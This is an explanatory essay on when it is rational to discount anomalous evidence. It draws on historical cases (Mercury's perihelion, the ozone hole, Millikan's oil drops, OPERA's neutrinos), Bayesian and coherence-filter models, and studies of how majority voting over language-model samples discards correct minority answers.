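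Uranus soon drifted away from the new tables too. By the mid-1840s its position was off by roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full moon. By Duhem's reasoning, many different assumptions could have been at fault. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wondered whether gravity followed a slightly different law at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the law and assumed instead that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Each calculated where that planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted position.

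In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, moves slowly round the sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. After allowing for all of them, Le Verrier still had 38 seconds of arc per century unexplained, a figure that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb later revised to about 43. At that rate, the excess takes about three million years to add up to a full circle.

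Le Verrier tried the same solution again and proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a planet there, which was named Vulcan, but decades of searching never confirmed it. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 2.00000016, which fitted Mercury's motion but had no other justification. Newcomb used Hall's adjustment in his tables, so astronomers could predict Mercury's position without being able to explain its motion.

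As Chinn and Brewer note, astronomers did not give up Newton's theory over Mercury, and assumed that a solution would turn up within it. The solution came instead from general relativity, which Albert Einstein showed in November 1915 gives the missing 43 seconds without any adjustment. The anomaly had been known for 56 years by then. An unseen body explained the anomaly in Uranus's orbit but not the one in Mercury's, and nobody could have predicted this from the size or shape of the misfit.

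### The ozone readings that nobody deleted

In the popular version of the ozone hole's discovery, NASA's satellites had measured Antarctic ozone for years, but the software deleted any reading too low to be believable, so NASA learned of the hole only when British scientists reported it in 1985.

The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing at meetings that NASA's software had deleted the readings that showed the Antarctic ozone hole, so he asked NASA what had happened. He published the reply in a letter to the IMS Bulletin, *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In it, Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone-processing team, called the story a myth and traced it to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and a small fraction were always faulty. Because nobody had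 reported a reliable reading below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) before 1983, the software flagged any reading that low as possibly wrong, but it did not delete the flagged readings.

Flagged data can still go unused. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the satellite measured ultraviolet light, which software converted into an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process anything far outside that range, which led to a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. To get usable figures, the team had to create new profiles for low ozone by extrapolating from the existing ones.

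Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not reach the October 1983 data until mid-1984. It noticed a sudden jump in flags and suspected the ageing satellite. The team checked the data against readings from the ground station at the South Pole, where operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths and reported about 300 units when the satellite showed less than 180. The incorrect figure looked trustworthy partly because it was normal, and the team became cautious about its own correct data. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite data, and in December the team submitted a summary of its results for a conference the following August. The British paper, by Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, came out in May 1985.

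Farman was more critical of NASA's part. In an oral-history interview, quoted in a reader's comment on the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt's RealClimate post about the episode, he says that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. He did grant that "at least they didn't delete it". Bhartia and McPeters say that the team found the problem within hours. All three had a stake in the story, but the December summary supports NASA on the main point, since the team submitted it five months before the British paper appeared.

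Much of the delay arose because researchers did not know what others had measured. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed the low ozone values at the British station at Halley Bay. His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there passed it to the satellite team. The international archive that the team used did not include Halley Bay's readings. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed.

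### Feynman's story about the electron

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they moved between two metal plates. His value was about 0.6% too low. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman claimed that later physicists each published a number a little higher than the last, until they reached the right value. He said they hunted for a mistake when their result was far above Millikan's but didn't look so hard when it was close to his.

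The story is now a stock example. Trpin and Justin use it to illustrate how a preference for coherence can hold science back. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) suggests that wider error margins might have spared scientists the "multiple decades" they took to reach the right value.

The published values of the electron charge don't seem to have risen gradually. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the values its author could find. Most of those up to 1939 appear below, with their differences from the modern value of 1.6022 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

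| Year | Method | Value (× 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Oil drops (Millikan) | 1.5920 | −0.64% |
| 1928 | X-rays | 1.5924 | −0.61% |
| 1929 | Review of earlier work | 1.5911 | −0.69% |
| 1929 | X-rays | 1.5988 | −0.21% |
| 1931 | X-rays | 1.6031 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | X-rays (three measurements) | 1.6023 to 1.6030 | +0.01% to +0.05% |
| 1936 | Oil drops | 1.6071 | +0.31% |
| 1936 | Oil drops | 1.5850 | −1.07% |
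| 1937 | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 | −0.15% |
| 1939 | X-rays | 1.6019 | −0.01% |

The values for the electron's charge stay near Millikan's until 1929, jump to the right level by 1931, and then scatter on both sides of it. The jump came with a new method that didn't involve air. As NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains, physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, which told them the number of atoms in a mole (N). They already knew the charge needed to deposit a mole of a metal such as silver on an electrode (F), and dividing F by N gives the charge of one electron.

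The indirect X-ray value differed from Millikan's by about fourteen times his stated uncertainty. In the later 1930s, physicists traced most of the gap to Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air. That figure rested almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle error. When physicists recalculated Millikan's value with the correct viscosity, it agreed with the X-ray value.

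They also did not hide the conflict while it lasted. A 1935 review, quoted in an answer on the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, reports both rival values and the difference between them, which was more than seven parts in a thousand.

Feynman's claim of a steady upward drift is wrong, at least for the values in this list. He may still have been right about some laboratories, because published values don't show what people threw away before publishing. The 1928 X-ray value, suspiciously close to Millikan's, is the kind of result he had in mind.

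Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes measurements of the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property with a value of about 2. Around 1915, the American physicist Samuel Barnett measured 2.0 and 2.3. He then heard that Einstein and Wander de Haas had found about 1, repeated his experiments, and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. Measurements of the speed of light have also clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another. *Not Normal* (2016), which compares repeated measurements across several fields, finds that physics results agree more closely when they are published close together in time, while medical results show no such pattern. Expectations could cause this agreement, but so could shared methods. For example, physicists who repeated Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge with the same wrong value for the viscosity of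 air would have made the same error, however open-minded they were.

### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. Over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under Gran Sasso in Italy, the neutrinos' measured travel time was about 60 nanoseconds shorter than light's would have been. The result was significant at six sigma, meaning that random error alone would produce a result at least this extreme about once in a billion tries.

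Most physicists didn't believe it. Justin and Trpin, in *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, contrast it with the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, which had weaker statistics but which physicists readily accepted because their theory predicted it. Physicists also had an earlier observation to set against OPERA's. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. Had they been faster than light by OPERA's margin, they would have arrived about four years early. (They carried much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so the comparison wasn't conclusive.)

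The six-sigma significance of OPERA's result did not account for a fault in the timing equipment. OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same early arrival, because both runs used the faulty equipment. Early in 2012 the team found that a fibre-optic cable was not properly connected, which had delayed a time signal and made the neutrinos appear to arrive early. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same underground laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found no sign that they travelled faster than light.

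The physicists who doubted OPERA's published result were right, and they could still test it. They did not need to settle how much a surprising report should change someone's beliefs, which is a question for probability theory, before looking for the fault.

### How true anomalies survived

Several of these corrections depended on raw records. NASA could recalculate its Antarctic ozone values because it still had the measurements of light. If it had stored only the processed values that passed the checks, new profiles would not have helped. Millikan wrote that his paper covered every drop he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days, but according to Jeng, his notebooks show that he left out a number of them. He excluded some because the equipment had clearly failed, and a few only because their charge was too far from the value he believed in. Historians can tell these cases apart because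 Millikan kept the notebooks.

Repeating a measurement helped when scientists used a different instrument. OPERA's second run could not reveal the fault in its first because both runs shared it. Physicists could use X-rays to check Millikan's value for the electron's charge because that method, unlike his, did not depend on the viscosity of air. A different instrument can also be wrong, as the South Pole station was, and scientists then need a third measurement to find out which of the two to trust.

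Someone also has to care enough about an anomalous result to pursue it. Shanklin recalls in the comments on RealClimate that he was the first to plot Halley Bay's lowest spring readings over many years, and that the plot convinced Farman something was really happening. Chubachi's readings were just as real, but no one took them up in the same way. Historians have found no standard response to such results. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn summarise some case studies in which famous scientists made a point of pursuing surprising results and others in which scientists ignored them.

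### The anomalies nobody remembers

People tell the stories of Mercury and the ozone hole because those anomalies turned out to be real. Histories of science rarely mention the strange readings that disappeared when a technician tightened a connector. So these two cases alone don't show that scientists should take anomalies much more seriously than they do.

False anomalies enter the record mainly when they are spectacular, like OPERA's, or when many people believe them. Jeng reports that between 1903 and 1906, about 100 French scientists and doctors wrote roughly 300 papers on N-rays, a supposed new kind of radiation that they detected as faint lines on white surfaces in dark rooms. Many other researchers could not see the lines. N-rays did not exist, and the observers had convinced themselves that they saw the lines.

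The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, estimated in 1988 that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. This is one physicist's impression, and nobody can check it, because there is no full list of the anomalous results that turned out to be wrong. If it is roughly right, dismissal is a sensible first reaction, even though it rejects every real discovery. How much harm that does depends on what happens to the result afterwards. Bouvard dismissed the old sightings of Uranus in 1821, but they were still in print when Le Verrier and Adams used them to look for Neptune.

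## When is it rational to discount evidence that does not fit?

Physicists who get a strange result usually suspect the equipment first, and they are often right. They can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate how much the result should change their minds. The theorem also shows what they lose by discarding the result.

### Three reports against a good theory

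Suppose a well-tested theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and an experiment looks for an effect that the theory rules out. If the theory is wrong, the experiment shows the effect with probability 0.9. If the theory is right, a hidden equipment fault produces the same reading with probability 0.01. The reading is 90 times as likely if the theory is wrong, so each report of the effect multiplies the odds that the theory is wrong by 90, as long as faults in different experiments are independent.

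Those odds start at 1 to 9,999. They become 90 to 9,999 after one report, 8,100 to 9,999 after two, and 729,000 to 9,999 after three. The table gives the probability that the theory is wrong in this case and in two others.

| Reports of the effect | Faults are independent | All the experiments share one fault | Scientist deletes each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
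| Two | 45% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Three | 99% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

After one anomalous reading, a scientist should still be more than 99% sure of the theory. Among a million theories like this one, 100 would be wrong, and the experiment would give an anomalous reading for 90 of those. Faults would produce the same reading for 9,999 of the correct theories. A scientist who attributes every first anomalous reading to a fault will therefore be right more than 99% of the time.

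Two scientists who both start from a probability of 1 in 10,000 can agree that the first report is probably a fault and still end up with very different probabilities. One gives the report the little weight it deserves, which raises her probability to 0.9%. The other deletes it, so his probability is still 1 in 10,000 when the second report arrives. He deletes that one for the same good reason, and he would still be at 1 in 10,000 after a hundred reports.

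The first scientist discounts the evidence by giving it little weight, because an error is the more likely explanation. The second erases it, so later judgements cannot draw on it. Bayes' theorem supports heavy discounting here, but not erasing.

The first scientist would be taking a risk if she kept her updated probability but threw away her notes. If she learned after the third report that all three experiments had used the same faulty clock, she would need the notes to work out that her 99% should have been less than 1%. Keeping a record of anomalies also protects her against false ones.

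### When the reports share a fault

If one fault would affect all three experiments, repeating the experiment adds no support for the effect. In the table, the probability that the effect is real even falls slightly, because a real effect would show up in all three experiments only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while the shared fault, if present, would produce the same result in all three every time.

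Even a small risk of a shared fault makes repeated results much weaker evidence. If a tenth of the 1% risk comes from a fault common to all three experiments and the rest is independent, three reports raise the probability that the theory is wrong to about 7%, rather than 99%. A report from a different instrument adds much more evidence than another repeat. After three reports with a fully shared fault, one report from equipment with independent faults raises the probability from 0.7% to about 40%.

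The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a real case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. Researchers had reported that Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time, and got 9,410 right. By luck, she would have got about 7,420. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy would be 0.999..., with more than a hundred nines.

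Stewart's card-guessing scores could also have come from recording errors, a hidden mirror, selective reporting or fraud. Jaynes put his starting odds for telepathy at 1 in 10 billion. If trickery or error had even a one in a million chance at the start and would produce the same scores, the probability of telepathy could never rise above about 1 in 10,000, however many more cards Stewart guessed. More data of the same kind would support both explanations equally, so the ratio of their probabilities would not change.

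Jaynes concluded that a person may tell the truth and not be believed, even by people who are reasoning correctly. Educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, until a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. Jaynes had a similar experience when other researchers did not at first believe that his new method for analysing signals was orders of magnitude better than the old one. He and his colleague won them over by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on data they chose. This made error or deception a less likely explanation, which further results from the same laboratory could not have done.

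### Storing the interpretation and losing the evidence

Scientists can lose evidence if they record only their interpretation of a result and not the result itself. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models people deciding between two possibilities, A and B. Some signals favour A, some favour B, and some are ambiguous. Each person interprets an ambiguous signal as favouring whichever possibility already seems more likely, then remembers only that interpretation.

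In their example, a clear signal is right two times in three, so it doubles the odds of the possibility it favours. The two people differ only in their starting beliefs. Both see the same sequence of signals, with three clear ones for A, two clear ones for B and five ambiguous ones.

| | Starts out favouring A | Starts out favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A at the start | 0.75 | 0.25 |
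| At the end, if they keep ambiguous signals as ambiguous | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| At the end, if they store only their interpretations | 0.995 | 0.02 |

If both people keep the full record, they move towards A, and with enough signals both would become sure of the truth. If they store only their interpretations and enough signals are ambiguous, one of them can become permanently certain of the wrong answer.

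Fryer and colleagues also asked more than 600 people online to read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. People's earlier opinions influenced which side they thought a summary supported, and on at least one of the topics more than half moved further from the average view. The experiment is more direct evidence for the model's claim that beliefs affect interpretation than for its claim about what people store.

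### A filter based on coherence

The scientist who deletes implausible reports needs a rule for identifying them. Justin and Trpin simulated a rule that rejects any evidence that would make an agent's beliefs less coherent. They also reported a larger set of runs in the journal *Synthese*.

On each simulated day, it may be cloudy, it may rain, a sprinkler may be on, and the grass may be wet. It rains on 80% of cloudy days and 20% of clear days, the sprinkler is on more often when the sky is clear, and either rain or the sprinkler usually wets the grass. The agents know which events influence which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds, they observe 100 days and use them to estimate the probabilities.

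An ordinary agent adopts the new estimates. A filtering agent finds the most probable combination of events under its new estimates, such as "cloudy, raining, sprinkler off, grass wet", and scores that combination's coherence with one of three measures, including Shogenji's and the overlap measure. If the score is lower than the one for its old beliefs, the agent rejects the evidence and keeps those beliefs.

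The researchers corrupted the data in two ways. For random noise, they flipped between 5% and 30% of the observed values, so that a rainy day might appear dry. For systematic bias, they gave the agents a 5% to 30% chance of drawing observations from a second, distorted world. For example, they imagine a sprinkler company that wants to play down how often rain wets the grass.

The table shows how much closer to the truth the filtering agents ended up than the ordinary ones in the *Synthese* runs, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero when an agent's probabilities match the world's and grows as they move apart. A positive number in the table means the filter helped. Agents with good starting beliefs began with every probability within 0.05 of the truth, while those with poor starting beliefs could be off by up to 0.4.

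| Noise level or chance of bias | Noise, good start | Noise, poor start | Bias, good start | Bias, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 10% | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 15% | +0.24 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 20% | +0.37 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| 25% | +0.49 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | +0.59 | +0.12 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

When at least a quarter of the values were random errors, the filter helped even agents who started with poor beliefs. In fairly clean data, it held back agents who had a lot to learn. With biased data it almost never helped, though the harm was small for agents who started close to the truth.

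The results were similar after 500 rounds. When agents saw only 20 days per round, the filter did worse, and the filtering agents lost between 0.09 and 0.24 with biased data. Both effects grew in a larger network of eight events, with gains of up to 1.43 under noise and losses of up to 0.51 under bias.

### Why a biased picture can be more coherent than the truth

The coherence scores help explain the difference between noise and bias. On Shogenji's measure, "cloudy, raining, sprinkler off, grass wet" scores about 2.9 under the true probabilities. Randomly flipping 30% of the values weakens the apparent links between events and lowers the score to about 1.2. An agent with accurate beliefs will usually reject such data, which is the right decision.

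Suppose a biased source exaggerates the link between clouds and rain, so that it seems to rain on 95% of cloudy days and only 5% of clear ones. The same combination now scores about 3.3, because the source gives a more coherent picture by leaving out most of the real exceptions, such as dry cloudy days. Once an agent has accepted that picture, its filter rejects accurate data because the true exceptions in them would pull the score back towards 2.9.

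Justin and Trpin suggested this mechanism to explain their results for biased data. For the *Synthese* runs, they deliberately made the distorted world less coherent than the real one, but the filter still did slight harm. Part of the reason may be that a filtering agent never moves to a less coherent set of beliefs, so an agent whose starting beliefs are more coherent than the truth will reject accurate data from the beginning. This would also explain why the loss for agents with poor starting beliefs was about as large at a 5% chance of bias as at 30%.

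A later simulation shows that the harm can last when the false picture is the more coherent one. In *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin (2025) started groups of ten agents with beliefs that matched a misleading source. At first all their data came from that source, but its share fell by one percentage point per round, so from round 100 onwards every observation was accurate. Agents that did not filter their evidence reliably learned the truth. By round 300 the filtering agents had each been offered about 20,000 accurate observations of their own, but on average their beliefs had hardly changed since round 100.

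### What the simulations leave out

These worlds are tiny, and the agents already know which events can influence which. Real anomalies sometimes matter because scientists are wrong about what influences what, as when an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Justin and Trpin describe their results as possible explanations, not predictions about real scientists.

The comparison is also between two extremes. Ordinary agents take all the data at face value and filtering agents throw out whole batches, so neither can discount data by giving it less weight. For example, with 30% of values flipped, a sprinkler that is off 70% of the time appears to be off only 58% of the time. An agent who knew the error rate could correct for this without rejecting any data, since (0.58 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 0.7. So in noisy data, the filter has only been shown to beat agents who make no allowance for noise. Justin and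 Trpin propose testing softer filters that tolerate small drops in coherence, but those would still reject evidence outright beyond some threshold.

One objection is that scientists rarely know whether their data are noisy or biased, or how accurate their beliefs were to begin with. Justin and Trpin reply that scientific consensus is some evidence that existing beliefs are accurate, and that industry funding is a warning that data may be biased. But consensus is a weak guide in the cases that matter most, because an important anomaly is often evidence against the consensus.

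Groups may be able to filter evidence more safely than individuals. Justin (2026), in *Med resnico in skladnostjo*, describes a newer simulation, developed with Trpin, in which agents use coherence to decide what to share with colleagues. If the agents start with different beliefs, a true result that one would suppress may fit the beliefs of another, who then shares it. The method still failed when the data were biased, even with diverse agents.

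Coates (2024), in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, tested a different rule, in which reviewers block a result if all of them think it favours the theory they reject. Ten simulated scientists had to work out which of two options was better, one that succeeded 51% of the time or one that succeeded 50% of the time. Blocking dissent usually made the group less likely to agree on the better option, even when one member was producing biased results on purpose. But a group already close to agreement was just as likely to get the right answer with blocking as without it, and reached it sooner.

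### Incoherence as a reason for doubt

In *Coherence in Science*, Goldberg and Khalifa (2022) defend a narrower role for coherence. They argue that if a scientist's belief clashes with justified claims in her scientific community, it is unjustified unless she can say more in its favour. But a belief is not justified merely because it fits those claims.

This describes well why physicists doubted that OPERA's neutrinos had travelled faster than light. But it applies to beliefs, and gives no reason to delete readings. The clash must also be with justified claims, so a widely shared prejudice doesn't count, although the people who share it may not be able to tell that it is unjustified.

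Filtering evidence goes further, and it conflicts with the principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their probabilities on all the evidence they have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the statistician I. J. Good defended this principle. Trpin and Justin reply that corrupted data may not count as evidence, in which case the filter is a rough way of deciding which data do.

The three-report calculation instead treats the fact that the instrument gave a certain reading as the evidence, and leaves open whether the effect is real. That fact remains true even if a fault caused the reading, so a reasoner never needs to delete it to avoid being misled.

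An agent can keep all its evidence only if it has enough memory. Justin and Trpin describe a model by Singer and colleagues in which agents with limited memory must forget an old reason before they can accept a new one. Some agents choose to forget a reason that goes against the view their reasons support overall. Singer and colleagues consider this a rational way to manage limited memory, but it leaves the group persistently polarised.

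## Does majority voting over a model's answers discard correct minority answers?

Majority voting, or self-consistency decoding, keeps only the most common of a model's answers, so it always discards a correct answer that is in the minority. This makes it a cruder filter than the ones Justin and Trpin simulated. Experiments can measure how often the correct answer is in the minority and test whether any method can identify it without overturning correct majority votes.

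Unlike training on the outcome of a vote, voting doesn't change the model, so correct answers that were outvoted can still be recovered if someone saves the samples.

### When voting finds the right answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), introduced the method. At the time, a model usually solved a reasoning problem by writing out a single chain of steps at temperature zero. The team instead sampled 40 chains per problem and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the steps. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method is still widely used.

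Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem often has several valid solutions that reach the same correct answer, while mistaken attempts tend to reach different answers. If so, the correct answer can win the vote without a majority of the samples, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer.

Suppose a model gets a question right 35% of the time. The table shows the chance that a majority vote returns the right answer in two cases. In the first, the model gives each of 13 wrong answers 5% of the time. In the second, it gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and each of four others 5% of the time. A random draw settles any tie.

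| Number of samples | Errors spread over 13 answers | One wrong answer has 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 57% | 38% |
| 16 | 90% | 33% |
| 40 | over 99% | 24% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 13% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 1% |

With more samples, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the most probable answer eventually wins. The right answer is almost certain to win in the first case, and the wrong answer in the second. Five samples still help slightly in the second case because they are enough to eliminate the rare errors but too few for the 45% answer to win reliably.

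The model is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy on a question doesn't determine whether voting will help unless that accuracy is above 50%. Below that, the result depends on how often the wrong answers match one another.

### Reasoning makes errors agree more, and makes them rarer

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They also differ from older models in size and training, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how the reasoning itself affects errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models that lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

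The study collected 74,944 answers, eight from each of eight models on 1,171 questions. Half came from two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, each run with and without reasoning to provide the controlled comparison.

Althoubi measured agreement among errors with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If n of the answers are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

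C = (sum over a of nₐ(nₐ − 1)) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, and three of those are 36 and two are 40. Then C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.4. C would be 1 if all five were the same and 0 if all five were different. The index for a set of questions is the average of C over the questions with at least two wrong answers.

In the table, a question counts as at risk if fewer than half of the eight answers are right. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, with four and ten options respectively.

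| Questions | Model size | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Questions at risk, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | 31.4% → 4.8% |
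| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 21.4% → 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. This would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, although the comparisons involve only two models and so aren't fully independent. Four of the rises are individually small enough to be due to chance.

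A model that reasons also gets fewer questions wrong, so the two averages cover different questions. The questions it still gets wrong may contain more tempting mistakes. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both versions made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

Agreement among wrong answers matters mainly when fewer than half of the answers to a question are right. Otherwise, the vote is almost always right, however the wrong answers are distributed. On average, reasoning also cut the share of questions with fewer than half of the answers right from 36.9% to 13.6%. The evidence for this effect is stronger than for the rise in the index, because the reduction is too large to be due to chance in all ten comparisons.

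The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed an average of a quarter of the errors, both for the four reasoning models and for the four non-reasoning models. On the other benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors. Reasoning models therefore don't seem to benefit less from voting overall, even though their wrong answers agree more often.

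But when a correct answer is outnumbered, majority voting usually discards it. On questions where between one and three of the eight answers were right, the vote returned the right answer 14.4% of the time for models that didn't reason and 9.8% for models that did. This difference is in the direction the collision index would predict, but it could be chance. On questions a model mostly got right, voting discarded the right answer at most 0.2% of the time.

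### Worse on most questions, better on average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested majority voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with wrong options designed to look plausible. Bahuguna sampled at least 64 answers per question from each of two small models that don't reason at length, then compared the expected accuracy of a 64-answer vote with that of a single answer. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But it raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

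These results are consistent because voting gains more accuracy on some questions than it loses on others. As the number of samples grows, voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, it is right 20% of the time and one wrong answer is more common. On the other 40, it is right 60% of the time. A single answer is right on 36% of the questions on average (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60%). A vote over many answers gets the 60 wrong and the 40 right, so overall accuracy rises to 40% even though voting lowers accuracy on most of the questions.

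Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most about 50 percentage points, because a correct answer that loses the vote had less than half of the samples. With four options, it can raise accuracy by almost 75 points, because a correct answer can win with little more than a quarter of the samples. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

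The headline percentages overstate the harm because they treat a fall from 2% to 0% the same as a fall from 47% to 0%. Llama also did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. More worryingly, agreement was a poor guide to which votes to trust. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when the winning answer had less than half of the votes.

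Voting can also do harm when the wrong answers rarely match each other. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at full precision and in a version compressed to use less memory. They compared a vote over five samples with the model's single answer at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the problems, voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts, and a wrong answer into a right one on 4% to 12.5%. Voting corrected more answers than it spoiled in seven of the eight tests. In the eighth, it lowered compressed Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 from 12.5% to 9.5%.

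In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of them, the right answer was among the five samples but lost the vote. Yang and colleagues conclude that drawing more samples is not the obvious remedy. But with so few votes for the winner, the result depends partly on chance. In the example with errors spread over 13 answers, the vote fails 43% of the time with five samples and 10% of the time with 16. More samples would help on those problems where the model gives the right answer more often than any other, but nobody has measured how many of the harmful cases are like this. The researchers also drew only one set of five samples per problem, so a second draw might flip different answers.

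### When no sample is right

On some questions, every sample contains the same error, so there is no correct minority answer to discard. Tan and colleagues found that such errors hardly decline as models get larger. They also tested whether software could detect these errors, scoring each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5.

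One common error detector measures how much the samples vary in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied from sample to sample and 0.46 on unanimous ones. Much of that drop comes from how the researchers chose the errors, since unanimous errors have no variation to measure. More surprisingly, a detector trained on the model's internal activity also dropped, from 0.92 on varied errors to 0.79 on unanimous ones, which suggests that unanimous errors resemble correct answers inside the model too.

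A different model can help catch errors that one model makes unanimously. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a detector trained on a second model's activity as it read the answer raised the detection score on unanimous errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

Most of these experiments use small models, but the pattern also appears in stronger ones. Bahuguna describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings. The models got about nine in ten right. Of their errors, 60% were answers that stayed the same across at least 80% of the wordings. The two models also shared these stable errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. This is consistent with the 9.6% figure, since a small overlap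 can still be well above chance. A second model is therefore only partly independent of the first.

### Why confidence doesn't settle the vote

An obvious improvement would be to weight each answer by the model's confidence in it. A minority answer could then win if the model was confident in it and unsure of the majority answer.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by the average probability that the model assigned to the words in its chain of reasoning. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K with the weights and 74.4% without them. The weights were nearly equal because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

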